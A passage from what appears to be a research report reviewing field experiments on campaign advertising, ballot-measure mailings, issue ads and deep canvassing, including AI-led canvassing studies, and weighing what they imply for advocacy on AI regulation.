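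A larger study, *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, does find "small but meaningful variation" in how well advertisements persuaded people. It analyses 617 advertisements that 51 campaigns tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. This need not contradict Coppock and colleagues, who had far fewer respondents and could have missed differences of that size.

These were all survey experiments, and Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that such experiments probably overstate what campaigns achieve. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) avoided that problem by randomly choosing which precincts would get digital advertisements and using actual vote counts. They found a small effect on the Democratic vote share, which they estimated fairly precisely.

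Evidence from election returns is more favourable to television advertising, especially for less prominent offices. Researchers compared neighbouring counties in the same state that belong to different television markets and so see different numbers of political advertisements. Across more than 4,500 races from 2000 to 2018, they measured how each party's vote changed with its advertising lead over the last two months. A lead of 100 airings was worth about 0.02 percentage points in a presidential race, 0.04 to 0.06 in a Senate race, 0.08 to 0.09 in a House race and about 0.35 in a race for state treasurer. The estimated cost of an extra vote was $365 for president and $125 for governor.

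Nobody randomised these advertisements, so the estimates assume that neighbouring counties would otherwise have moved in parallel. Advertising in later elections did not predict earlier results, which supports that assumption, because it would have done so if parties advertised where they were already gaining. Advertising for one office also had little effect on votes for other offices. This suggests that the advertisements persuaded voters rather than bringing more of a party's supporters to the polls, which should have helped all of that party's candidates.

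Much of the apparent conflict with Kalla and Broockman arises because most field experiments test a single contact, while the county comparison measures one party's advantage over a whole autumn of advertising. A House candidate who led by 1,000 airings would gain 0.8 or 0.9 points, but each airing would add too little for an experiment to detect. Kalla and Broockman accept that many tiny effects could add up.

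They do disagree about the lower offices. Kalla and Broockman find no effect in general elections at any level of government, and in their theory the party label is equally powerful in all of them. The television results suggest that voters are easier to persuade, despite the label, when they know little about the candidates. In one series of large surveys, 47% of respondents on average could not say how liberal or conservative a House candidate was. Information about an obscure candidate can still be new to voters in October, which fits the 2020 experiments on Biden. For a group that buys advertisements because of candidates' positions on AI, the same lead in airings should therefore have a larger effect in a state race than in a presidential one.

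### Net votes per 1,000 conversations

Persuasion and mobilisation can be compared by how much each adds to a candidate's margin. For persuasion, each voter who switches counts twice:

net votes = conversations × effect on vote share × 2

At the average effect of 0.58 points for personal contact near a general election, 1,000 conversations yield 1,000 × 0.0058 × 2, or about 12 net votes. The mobilisation estimate uses the formula from the previous section and the effect of Working America's turnout canvass in North Carolina, which comes from the same organisation and election year. The article gives this effect as nearly 2 points in one place and nearly 2.5 in another, and the table uses 2.

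| Use of 1,000 conversations | Effect, in points | Net votes |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion near a general election | 0.58 (−0.50 to 1.66) | 12 (−10 to 33) |
| Persuasion of voters chosen through early experiments, Ohio | 2.75 (0.30 to 5.20) | 55 (6 to 104) |
| Mobilisation, 90% of contacts supporters | 2 | 16 |
| Mobilisation, 60% of contacts supporters | 2 | 4 |

On these figures, mobilisation beats ordinary persuasion only if at least 79% of the people contacted support the candidate. The comparison favours persuasion, though, because it assumes that everyone who is persuaded votes and because the 0.58 includes the retargeted canvasses. The randomised 2016 experiments alone averaged slightly below zero. Kalla and Broockman conclude that Working America's canvassers would have gained more net votes by mobilising existing supporters. That is probably right for a campaign with a good list of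 supporters who might not vote, but such a list runs out, and a candidate who is well behind may have to persuade other voters.

If the 11-point effect in Philadelphia's primary had lasted until the vote, 1,000 conversations would have gained the candidate 110 to 220 net votes, depending on how many of the switched votes came from the main rival. Even the cautious average of 1.2 points would give 12 to 24. Kalla and Broockman suggest that interest groups may therefore find it easier to threaten officeholders in primaries than in general elections. By that reasoning, an AI safety group would look for primaries in which the leading candidates differ on AI regulation. But this inference is based on canvasses and mailings about candidates in general, and a message about AI alone might move fewer votes.

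## Changing opinions on issues without party labels

On a ballot measure, citizens vote for or against a proposed law, and the ballot does not say which party favours it. Kalla and Broockman's theory therefore predicts that campaign contact should work even in the last weeks before the vote. Voters have also usually heard far less about a change to property tax elections than about a candidate for president, so they may learn something new from a leaflet or a canvasser.

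### Ballot measures

The evidence supports this prediction, though it comes from few campaigns. Kalla and Broockman combined 23 estimates of how contact changed votes on ballot measures. The average effect was 3.23 percentage points (95% interval 1.44 to 5.03), compared with 0.13 points for candidates in the last two months of a general election. Timing does not explain the difference, because all the ballot-measure experiments also took place close to election day.

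The 23 estimates come from only five studies, and more than half of them from a single mailing in Oregon.

| Campaign | Contact | Estimates | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve measures in Oregon, 2008 | Mailed voter guides | 12 | −0.25 to 2.8 |
| Coalition against five measures, 2008 | Up to four visits and two phone calls | 5 | 3.0 to 6.3 |
| Prison sentences and health insurance, Los Angeles, 2004 | Canvassing | 4 | −0.2 to 23.8 |
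| Collective bargaining | Canvassing | 1 | 6.5 |
| Sales tax for public transport, 2003 | Canvassing | 1 | 2.3 |

The average of 3.23 is probably somewhat too high. The Los Angeles estimates have margins of error of 20 points or more, so the 23.8 is very weak evidence. The coalition's figures may also be double what they should be. Kalla and Broockman say in their appendix that they calculated these from the average number of "no" votes per precinct. For a measure on affirmative action, that number was only 9.4% of the votes cast in the control group. But the measure was decided by 2 points overall, so about half of all voters must have voted no. The 9.4% looks more like the margin by which "no" was ahead. If so, the coalition's effects were between 1.5 and 3.2 points, because a change in the margin is twice the change in vote share.

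The Oregon estimates are the most precise and average 1.9 points, so about 2 points is a safer expectation than 3.23 for a group planning a mailing.

Votes can also follow party lines when the ballot has no party labels. In *Explaining Ballot Initiative Contest Outcomes in California, Oregon, and Washington*, Stroo (2014) found that in many cases a county's votes on initiatives closely followed its party attachment. Voters were not necessarily copying their party, since people who share a party also tend to share opinions. Either way, a ballot measure campaign may face many voters who have already decided based on their general politics.

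### The Oregon voter guides

The Oregon mailing is the best test of whether a campaign can change votes on a policy. For *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, Rogers and Middleton (2012) worked with Defend Oregon, a political action committee that supported four of the twelve measures on the state's November 2008 ballot and opposed the other eight. The committee planned to send voter guides to about 85% of households with a registered voter, leaving out those whose members seemed unlikely to vote.

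Rogers and Middleton chose 700 small and medium-sized precincts in Oregon, with 320,921 registered voters in total, and randomly assigned 500 to receive the guides and 200 to receive nothing. Precincts are the smallest areas for which Oregon publishes vote counts, so the researchers could measure the effect on actual votes without surveying anyone.

The guides summarised the measures and recommended how to vote on them. Defend Oregon used commercial data to guess each household's politics and wrote three main versions. About half the households got one designed to look especially even-handed. Conservative households got one about government waste and taxes, and progressive households got one that named the group's well-known progressive partners. Many households with children also received a guide about education, and some young voters got their own version.

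After adjusting for how the precincts usually vote, Rogers and Middleton found that the guides moved the vote in the direction the group wanted on ten of the twelve measures. The margin on these ten shifted by 2.5 to 5.1 points, or about 1.3 to 2.6 points of vote share. The effect was clear for nine of them and uncertain for the tenth, which concerned building permits. The vote did not move on the other two measures, which had no organised opposition and passed easily. Only the progressive guide mentioned them.

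Turnout and the share of voters who left a measure blank were about the same with and without the guides, except for a small change in blank votes on one measure. The guides therefore seem to have won over people who would have voted the other way.

Two measures would probably have passed without the mailed guides. Measure 61, which set mandatory prison sentences for certain crimes, lost by about 2 points statewide, and Measure 64, which penalised the use of some publicly collected money for politics, lost by about 1 point. The guides moved the margin on each by about 5 points. The experiment left out the largest precincts, but the effect did not vary with size among the precincts it covered. Even half the estimated effect would have defeated both measures. This is unusually direct evidence that a campaign determined whether proposals became law.

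In Oregon, the guides helped the two contested measures that the group supported nearly as much as they hurt the ones it opposed. This bears on an older dispute, because several researchers who compared campaigns without randomisation had concluded that money could defeat a ballot measure but not pass one.

Assuming 75 cents per guide, Rogers and Middleton calculated that the mailing cost $1.84 for each vote it added to the margin, compared with $40 for the abortion mailing in the same year's Senate race. The figure is so low partly because it spreads the cost over twelve measures. By the same arithmetic, a group that cared about only one measure would have paid about $22 per vote.

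Some features of the election probably helped. Oregon votes by mail, and the guides arrived at about the same time as the ballots, so people could consult them while voting. Voters who had to answer twelve questions may also have welcomed clear recommendations from a source that seemed neutral. Rogers and Middleton suggest both explanations but did not test them. An AI safety group that mailed a leaflet about a single bill would have neither advantage, and readers might immediately recognise it as advocacy.

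### Issue advertising on television

Most policy advertising reaches people when they have no vote to cast. Kalla and Broockman studied this situation in *“Outside Lobbying” over the Airwaves* (2021), the first field experiment on how interest groups' television advertisements affect opinions on issues. Immigrant-rights and LGBTQ-rights groups paid for the campaign and chose the advertisements.

The researchers surveyed 31,404 voters in six states in February 2020. They then randomly assigned them to three weeks of advertisements about either immigration or discrimination against gay and transgender people, so that each group could serve as the comparison for the other. Kalla and Broockman's *Online Appendix* describes the four advertisements:

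- A white woman explains that she used to think immigrants should "get in line", until she learned that there is no line.
- A business owner named Eddie tells how he came to the United States through the asylum process.
- MariCruz, who came without documents to give her son a better future, appears with a co-worker, and the screen shows how much undocumented workers pay in taxes.
- A Christian couple who own a small business argue that nobody should be refused service for being gay or transgender.

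Everyone in the immigration groups was assigned the first advertisement and either the second or the third. As in the Working America studies, the surveys covered many subjects to hide their purpose. Kalla and Broockman randomly chose whether each person's survey invitation went out while the advertisements were still running, one day after they stopped, or three days after.

Three of the advertisements had little effect on opinion, and the fourth had an effect that faded within a day. One advertisement included a fact about the taxes that undocumented immigrants pay, and voters did remember it.

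Many viewers seem to have paid little attention. The advertisements played at least once in about 61% of the homes assigned to them, with a median of 11 to 13 views. Yet the immigration advertisements raised the share of people who recalled seeing anything on television about the treatment of immigrants by only 4 to 5 percentage points.

Conditions were otherwise favourable. The researchers knew of no other large television campaign on either subject, for or against, and people were watching more television than usual because the pandemic had just begun. Neither competing advertisements nor party labels on a ballot can explain the weak results. However, most Americans already knew a good deal about the immigration debate and the parties' positions on it. Advertisements about a less familiar subject might have done better.

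### Canvassing on campaign finance

Campaign finance rules are a drier subject than immigration, and in that respect closer to licensing or incident reporting for AI developers. Panagopoulos, Krasno and colleagues (2026), in *Pounding the Pavement*, tested whether canvassers could change people's views on these rules. After the 2016 election, the researchers recruited registered voters in Broome County, New York, for a series of online surveys. They randomly assigned people who answered the first survey to hear a gentle argument for regulating campaign money, a gentle argument against it, or a placebo message about fracking.

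Surveys 10 to 15 days and four to seven months after the visits measured both opinion and issue priority, which is how much weight a person gives an issue, whichever side they take. The argument against regulation may have strengthened support for it. The result for priority was clearer. People who heard an argument against their own view gave the issue more weight, and still did months later. Panagopoulos and colleagues suggest that the argument made them feel that a policy they favoured was under threat.

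This is one experiment in one county, and the backlash is uncertain. But it suggests that a short conversation can have a lasting effect on how much people care about a policy without persuading them to agree with the canvasser. An AI safety group that measured only support for its bill would miss this effect.

It also suggests that opponents can accidentally make people care more about an issue. If an industry group canvassed against AI regulation, some people who favoured regulation might come to see it as a higher priority. But this is an inference from campaign finance, and it would apply only to people who already had an opinion to defend.

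### Why the effects of advertising fade

The best evidence on how quickly the effects of advertising fade comes from a candidate's campaign. In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let researchers randomize when his television ads started in 18 media markets and how many ran. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues tracked voters' opinions throughout with short telephone interviews and reported the results in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011).

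According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing rose by 4.73 points in the weeks when the ads ran. A week later, the effect was −0.17 points, with an interval from about −3 to 2.6. A small part of the gain may have lasted, but most of it had gone. At full volume, the ads cost about $3 million a week.

In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) linked records of advertising in each media market to surveys of voters to estimate the half-life of advertising's effects, the time an effect takes to shrink by half. In the 2000 presidential race, the half-life was about four days, and a small part of the effect lasted at least six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, advertising had larger immediate effects, but the half-life was only one or two days and they detected no long-run effect. Nobody randomised these advertisements,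 so the estimates are less secure than those from Texas, but both studies suggest rapid decay.

Hill and his co-authors explain the pattern by distinguishing two ways of forming an opinion. Some people judge each message as they hear it and keep a running tally, such as a general liking for a candidate. The tally can last after they forget the message. Other people form an opinion only when asked, using whatever comes to mind, so an advertisement affects them only as long as they think of it. Most people don't think hard about political advertising, so most of its effect should be short-lived, with a little durable change among people who do.

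An experiment by Dennis Chong and James Druckman, which Hill and colleagues review, fits this account. Strong arguments about urban growth changed people's opinions, but most of the change had disappeared 21 days later. It lasted only among the few people who scored highest on a test of how much they like to think things through.

In candidate races, the other side's arguments and the party label may also weaken the effect of an early message, as Kalla and Broockman's theory implies. But the effect of an issue advertisement disappeared within a day when almost nobody was advertising against it, so forgetting is the more likely cause for issue advertising.

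Viewers remembered the fact about taxes, but the advertisements had no lasting effect on opinion. A person may recognise a fact when asked about it in a survey and still not think of it when giving an opinion on immigration. People can also accept that a fact is true but consider it irrelevant. A group that tests its advertisements should therefore not treat remembering the message as a sign of persuasion.

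These results concern advertisements, which ask little of the viewer. Some long doorstep conversations, known as deep canvassing, have had more durable effects.

### What fading means for timing

If an effect keeps the same half-life throughout, the amount left on a given day is

effect left = initial effect × (1/2)^(days since the campaign ÷ half-life in days)

Suppose an AI safety group's advertisements raise support for a ballot measure by 4 points, and the effect has a half-life of one week. If the vote takes place 30 days after the advertisements end, the group is left with

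4 × (1/2)^(30/7) = 4 × 0.051 ≈ 0.2 points

If the same advertisements had ended a week before the vote, 2 points would have been left, about ten times as much. A one-week half-life is also long compared with Hill's estimates. With the four-day half-life estimated for the 2000 presidential race, about 0.02 points would remain after 30 days.

The formula is simplified: it leaves out the small part of an effect that seems to last. Because of that part, early advertising is not completely wasted. In the 2000 race, about half of the advertising effect that remained on election day came from the last week, and the other half had built up over the previous five weeks.

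A short-lived effect can still change the result of a vote if it comes at the right time. Hill and his co-authors found the same pattern in county vote counts as in surveys, so people whose opinions had shifted only briefly did vote accordingly.

For a campaign with a fixed polling day, the lesson is to spend late. A group without one would have to keep renewing its effect. With a half-life of one week, an effect shrinks by about 9.4% each day. To hold support 4 points higher, the group would need to add about 0.38 points every day, which is equivalent to repeating the original campaign every 11 days, or about 34 times a year. This assumes that repeated advertising works as well as the first round, which is optimistic.

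### Which case a bill resembles

A bill in Congress has something in common with both a ballot measure and an issue campaign on television, but it matches neither exactly.

| | Ballot measure | Issue advertising with no vote | Bill in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Voters | Nobody, for the moment | Legislators |
| Is there a fixed date? | Yes | No | No |
| Is there a party cue? | Not on the ballot | Not in the advertisement, but often well known | Yes, once party leaders take sides |
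| Effect on opinion in the main experiment | About 2 points from a mailed guide | Little, and gone within a day | Not measured |

The television experiment is the closer match in most ways. When a group advertises in favour of a federal bill, viewers have no decision to make that week, and may never have one. The Oregon guides reached people who had a ballot to complete and wanted help with it. An AI safety group should therefore not expect to repeat the Oregon result by advertising for a bill, even with an equally good message. (For the AI-related questions that do go directly to voters, such as the 2026 ballot measures on data centres, Oregon is the better guide.)

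AI legislation may still resemble a ballot measure in that voters may not yet know which side their party is on. Licensing and pre-release testing are less familiar to most people than immigration, and the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. Information could move voters who don't know their party's position more than the television results suggest, but no experiment described here tested this. The advantage also might not last, because a bill close to passing would attract more news coverage and statements from party leaders, and voters would then learn their party's position shortly before the decision.

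The lack of a fixed date also matters less if the group can find smaller deadlines. Committees often announce a hearing or a vote in advance, so a group could concentrate its advertising in the week before, in the committee members' states. Opinion there would then be most favourable when those members had to decide. This would help only if the members noticed the change or heard from constituents, since the public doesn't vote on the bill.

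Raising the issue's priority may suit a bill better, because the group can't know months ahead when it will need public support. In Broome County, the increase in priority lasted at least four months, far longer than any effect of the television advertisements on opinion. However, the increase came from people hearing the other side's argument. Advocates for AI legislation could try to get the same reaction by telling supporters what a bill's opponents are saying, but they would need to test whether that works when the news comes from a friendly source.

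## Deep canvassing

In deep canvassing, the canvasser listens to someone without judging, and the two exchange stories from their own lives. Some of these conversations last only about ten minutes but have changed opinions for months, far longer than most advertising does. There is good evidence that deep canvassing can reduce prejudice towards groups such as immigrants, but much less evidence that it can win support for a policy like AI regulation.

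### How a conversation goes

Scripts vary, but a typical conversation has five steps:

1. The canvasser names the issue, explains that a decision on it may be coming, and asks the voter to rate their support for a proposal, for example from 0 to 10.
2. The canvasser asks for the reasons behind the rating and listens without arguing.
3. The canvasser asks whether the issue has ever touched the voter's own life, and tells a story in return.
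4. The canvasser connects the stories to the proposal.
5. The canvasser asks for a second rating, and asks what changed if the number moved.

In August 2024, The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, followed Melanie Mitchell, a canvasser for the progressive group Down Home North Carolina. One man told her that he opposed the government "telling women what to do". She asked whether anyone he knew had ever needed an abortion. He said no, but talked about becoming a father at 16 and raising four children. She told him that she had become dangerously ill while pregnant at 19 and had chosen an abortion. Then she described where the candidates for governor stood and suggested that he think of his daughters when he voted. He usually voted Republican, but said he would consider her candidate. A canvasser can't tell whether someone who says this means it or is being polite.

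### A fraud and a real experiment

Deep canvassing began after 52% of California's voters approved a ban on same-sex marriage in 2008. Dave Fleischer of the Los Angeles LGBT Center sent canvassers to the neighbourhoods where his side had lost most heavily, to ask people why they had voted for the ban. After thousands of conversations, the team concluded that its ideas about persuasion had been wrong and that only exchanging personal stories seemed to help.

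In December 2014, Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported in *Science* that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser changed people's attitudes toward same-sex marriage for at least nine months. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla admired the study and planned to extend it, but they soon found problems with the data, according to Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study*. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) showed that the answers supposedly collected before the canvass were statistically indistinguishable from those in an existing national survey, and that the changes over time looked like random numbers drawn from a bell curve. *Science* retracted the paper nine days after that report. Green had asked for the retraction, but LaCour did not agree to it, according to Retraction Watch's *Science retracts troubled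 gay canvassing study against LaCour's objections* (2015).

The retraction left open whether the conversations worked, because nobody had credibly measured their effect. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) did so in Miami. The county had just banned discrimination against transgender people, and the Los Angeles LGBT Center and the Florida group SAVE were canvassing voters because they expected a backlash. Broockman and Kalla invited 68,378 registered voters to an online survey on many subjects. They randomly assigned the 1,825 respondents to either a conversation about transgender people or a placebo conversation about recycling, and 56 canvassers reached 501 of them. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked voters about a time someone had judged them for being different and encouraged them to see a parallel with transgender people's lives.

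The conversations made voters feel warmer towards transgender people by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", and the treatment group was still more accepting three months later. By comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The conversations worked on both registered Democrats and Republicans, and first-time canvassers were effective too. The Assembly describes the result as one in ten people changing their attitudes, but an average can also rise by 10 points because many people move a little.

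In the surveys three days and three weeks after the visits, the treatment group was no more supportive of the county's law than the placebo group. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the placebo group did not know the word "transgender", so they defined it in the question from the sixth week on, and registered their reasoning in advance. The treatment group was then 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3. The gap was 0.40 points just after everyone watched an advertisement attacking such laws, and 0.30 points at three months.

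These policy estimates are less certain than the ones for prejudice. The 95% interval around the 0.36 estimate runs from about 0.04 to 0.68, and the intervals around the other two just include zero. Those two are significant only on a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction.

### Arguments with and without stories

Kalla and Broockman followed the Miami experiment with three larger ones, published in 2020, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places. One compared two versions of a conversation about unauthorised immigrants. Both contained the same arguments, but only one included the non-judgmental exchange of stories. The other two tested conversations with stories about transgender people, at the door and by phone.

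| Conversation | Effect, in standard deviations | Equivalent on an evenly split yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants, arguments only | None detected | |
| Immigrants, arguments and stories | 0.08 | 4 points |
| Transgender people, in person | 0.08 | 4 points |
| Transgender people, by phone | 0.04 | 2 points |

The conversations with stories about immigrants still had an effect at least four months later, which is the strongest evidence that deep canvassing does something ordinary issue canvassing does not. However, the conversations without stories were also shorter, so part of the difference may come from the extra time with the voter.

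The effects are also much smaller than the one in Miami. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, an effect of 0.08 standard deviations would be 2 points rather than 10. The later experiments included many more people, so a group planning a canvass should expect an effect closer to 0.08.

### Which part of the conversation persuades

A canvasser who exchanges stories asks questions, listens, draws parallels and tells stories of their own. Later experiments separated these elements and found most of them unnecessary for persuasion.

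In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) ran three field studies and a survey experiment that varied which stories the conversation included. Leaving out the prompts for voters' own stories did not weaken the effect. Hearing about the experience of someone from the group in question was enough.

Fleischer had come to nearly the opposite view. When his team called voters back six to nine months after a conversation, they remembered their own stories and that the canvassers were nice, but they had forgotten his stories. As with the television advertisements on immigration, people's memories were a poor guide to what had persuaded them.

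Listening seems to matter less than practitioners assume. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, had professional canvassers hold ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 people. The researchers separately randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser practised high-quality, non-judgmental listening. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy views, and the change was still there five weeks later. Good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser and made them think harder, but the story was just as persuasive without it.

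This result fits poorly with the theory behind the Miami script, that people change their minds durably when they think actively about a message. In the video calls, more thinking did not lead to more persuasion. However, these participants had already agreed to talk. On a doorstep, listening may still keep a stranger there long enough to hear the story.

Matching canvassers with demographically similar voters also seems unnecessary. In a small survey of campaigners and academics, 80% expected a canvasser of the voter's own race to be more persuasive. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested this in eight experiments with 6,139 people. In the canvassing experiments, the average effect was about 0.10 standard deviations, and shared race added 0.007, with an interval from about −0.05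 to 0.06. Shared age and gender made no meaningful difference either.

An AI safety group could therefore recruit whoever tells stories well. But nearly all these conversations were about social issues, which a canvasser can discuss without special knowledge. Voters might reasonably care whether someone canvassing about AI knows anything about it.

### Subjects on which it has done less well

Deep canvassing failed most clearly on abortion. In 2015, volunteers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center talked to about 450 voters in neighbourhoods that had voted against wider access to abortion. The experiment used the same design as the one in Miami, including the placebo conversation about recycling. The conversations had no effect on views of abortion policy or on stigma towards women who had had abortions, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out gains of more than about 0.05 standard deviations.

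The script may have been the problem. It asked voters to talk about mistakes they had made in their own relationships, and Kalla and Broockman later found that canvassers could leave out voters' own stories. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

In a later canvass for Planned Parenthood in Maine, 52 canvassers listened for the moral values, such as fairness, that each of 1,034 voters expressed, and then explained their position in terms of those values. *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla, Levine and Broockman, 2022) reports large effects on people's interest in taking action, such as writing to Congress, but only some evidence of change in their policy views. Interest in acting may be the more useful result for a group that wants constituents to contact legislators. However, as with the climate emails described earlier, the intentions people state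 in a survey may not predict what they do.

*Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025) reports a placebo-controlled experiment on criminal justice with two scripts, one that openly discussed racism against Black Americans and one that did not mention race. Both increased support for reducing the number of people in jail when researchers asked a week later. The effects held up less well after people heard an opposing message, and after six months. An AI bill with organised opponents would attract such messages, so this result is a reason not to rely on the Miami experiment alone.

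### Doors, conversations and cost

Between April and the end of August 2024, Down Home's canvassers knocked on 114,000 doors and had about 14,500 conversations, or roughly one for every eight doors. The group paid canvassers $22 an hour and estimated that each knock cost about $4.20, which works out to $33 per conversation. Some of those conversations probably ended early, since canvassers in a Canadian campaign on energy policy finished the script in only about two thirds of theirs.

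The cost of changing one person's mind depends on the cost of a knock, how often it leads to a conversation, and how often a conversation persuades:

cost per new supporter = cost per door ÷ (share of doors that yield a conversation × effect per conversation)

With Down Home's figures and an effect of 4 points, that is

$4.20 ÷ (0.127 × 0.04) ≈ $830

Mitchell's own experience suggests a similar figure. She knocked on more than 3,000 doors in about four months and thought she had shifted the views of about 20 people. At $4.20 a door, that comes to at least $630 per person, although her count is a guess made without a control group.

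On a ballot measure, $830 per supporter is about $415 for each vote added to the margin. Before adjusting for inflation, that is nearly twenty times the $22 that the Oregon voter guides would have cost a group promoting only one measure. The extra money may buy a longer-lasting effect, which matters little if the group can reach voters as they fill in their ballots, but much more if it doesn't know when the decision will come.

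Scale is an even bigger problem than price. To raise support for a bill by one percentage point in a district with 500,000 voters, an AI safety group would need 5,000 new supporters. That would take 125,000 conversations and nearly a million door knocks, at a cost of about $4 million, and canvassers would have to return to the same doors repeatedly. Deep canvassing is more realistic in a small town, or for a short list of voters the group has a particular reason to reach.

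### Conversations led by AI systems

If software could hold the conversation, most of the labour cost would disappear. *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants* randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with a large language model about either undocumented immigration or their preferences in smartphones. The immigration conversation immediately reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and increased support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14.

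Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 4.3. That is a notable result for a single conversation with a machine, but it concerns prejudice, and a group that wants a law would also need the change in policy views to last.

The transcripts fit the research on stories. Attitudes changed most in conversations where the AI asked about the person's experience of immigration, the person said they had none, and the AI then told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges of pure information did not predict any change. These sequences were not randomised, so the people who had them may also have been easier to persuade. Still, an AI system's lack of personal experience may not matter if the story can be about somebody else.

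A test on social media was less conclusive. In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a program that detected what a person was talking about and replied with suitable messages from a prepared set, including stories about transgender people. The program appeared to reduce prejudice after statistical adjustment. But people dropped out of the treatment and comparison groups at different rates, so those who remained may not have been comparable. The researchers calculated how much the effect could vary depending on how the missing people would have responded, and the range included zero.

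Dropout is a practical problem here as well as a statistical one. People can close a chat window more easily than they can walk away from someone on the doorstep, so an automated canvass might reach far more people but still lose many of them before the story. A group that warns the public about powerful AI might also find it hard to explain why it uses AI to persuade people.

### Policies that are not about a group of people

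A story about one immigrant may work because it leads the listener to see immigrants as individuals. If that is the whole explanation, deep canvassing will do little for AI policy, because AI risk has no corresponding group. Stories may instead work because one person's experience is more vivid than an argument, in which case they could help on any subject. The experiments on immigrants and transgender people can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict the same results.

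An experiment in the 2020 presidential race is somewhat encouraging. Canvassers phoned voters, swapped stories with them about neighbours helping each other in the pandemic and about struggles with health care, and then gave their personal reasons for supporting Joe Biden. The Assembly reports that every 100 completed calls produced 3.1 new Biden supporters. The calls were not about prejudice, and the effect is close to what the larger experiments would predict. But the canvassers spoke with only 695 voters, so the effect amounts to about 22 people and could easily be due to chance.

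Practitioners have already used the method on other policies. People's Action, an American organising network, has trained people to discuss climate change and paid sick leave, according to its *Deep Canvass Institute 2021 2023 Impact Report*. The best-documented case is the energy campaign that the environmental group Neighbours United ran in two small towns in British Columbia. Canvassers sought support for a transition to renewable energy in Trail and for an end to tax breaks for oil and gas companies in Cranbrook. Neighbours United's *Changing the Climate and Energy Conversation* reports "persuasion rates" of 40.1% in Trail and 37.3% in Cranbrook.

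These rates are not comparable with the experimental effects, because they count only people whom the group judged able to move significantly. Of everyone the canvassers spoke with, 22% moved in Trail and 10% in Cranbrook. There was also no control group, so the rates include anyone who gave a higher second rating to please the canvasser. This makes the second rating a poor measure of whether the conversation worked, although asking for it is a useful step in the conversation.

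Trail's council voted unanimously in April 2022 to move the town entirely to green energy by 2050, according to Future of Good's *Deep canvassing*. By then the canvassers had collected 506 signatures in favour. Only 264 people had changed their minds, so at least 242 signatures came from people who had not. Any influence the canvass had on the council may have come largely from finding existing supporters. Neighbours United later invited everyone it had canvassed in the two towns to a community discussion. Nine people came, none of whom had changed their minds at the door. The group now advises others to use deep canvassing only where a policy lacks enough supporters, and to skip the stories when a voter already agrees strongly.

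Controlled studies of policies like these are rare, and the few that exist are only loosely similar. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) involved brief doorstep conversations with 158 people. Research assistants read from a script, so the study tested a message about scientific agreement rather than an exchange of stories. *Narrative influence on support of a public policy* tested stories about nuclear power in the Netherlands, a closer match to AI because it is also a technology. But it measured behaviour soon after people encountered the story, and a follow-up with some of them produced no usable data. It is therefore still unknown whether a story can durably change support for a technology policy.

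### What a canvasser could say about AI

A conversation about AI would need to draw on an experience that ordinary voters have had. A canvasser could ask whether a company had ever sold the voter something before it worked properly, or whether a computer had ever made a decision about them that nobody could explain. The voter might mention a faulty car or a refused insurance claim. The canvasser would then tell a true story, perhaps about a parent who lost money to a caller with a cloned copy of a relative's voice, and ask whether independent experts should test the most powerful AI systems before companies release them.

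The last step is weak because voice cloning, though a good reason for laws against fraud, has little to do with licensing frontier models. The risks behind many AI safety bills, such as losing control of a very capable system, have not happened to anyone the canvasser knows. A former AI engineer could describe the day a system did something its developers had not expected, which is closer to the subject of the bill. Few canvassers have such a story, but they could tell the engineer's, since the story can be about somebody else.

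Before paying for an experiment, the group should find out whether voters will talk about AI. Down Home tried transgender issues and then education before it found that people would have a real conversation about abortion. Knocking on a few hundred doors would be enough to learn whether they would have one about AI.

A proper test would copy the Miami design, with a placebo conversation and a survey that voters don't connect with the visit. The group should ask about the specific provision it wants, because a voter who has become more worried about AI may still oppose licensing or prefer a different law. It should ask again after about four months, and after showing people the strongest argument from the bill's opponents. It could also record how many people contact their legislator after each type of conversation, which would be better evidence than a promise made at the door.

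A statistically significant effect could still be too small to justify the cost of the canvass. At $33 per conversation, each added supporter costs about $830 if the lasting effect is 4 points and $3,300 if it is 1 point. The group should decide before the test the most it would pay per added supporter, and drop the method if the test shows a higher cost.

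## Testing messages about AI risk and regulation

Researchers have run several survey experiments on AI since 2024. Most found that a short text can change people's answers about AI policy, usually by a few percentage points. As with messages tested in other survey experiments, these texts might have less effect in a letter or a television advertisement.

### What short texts have changed

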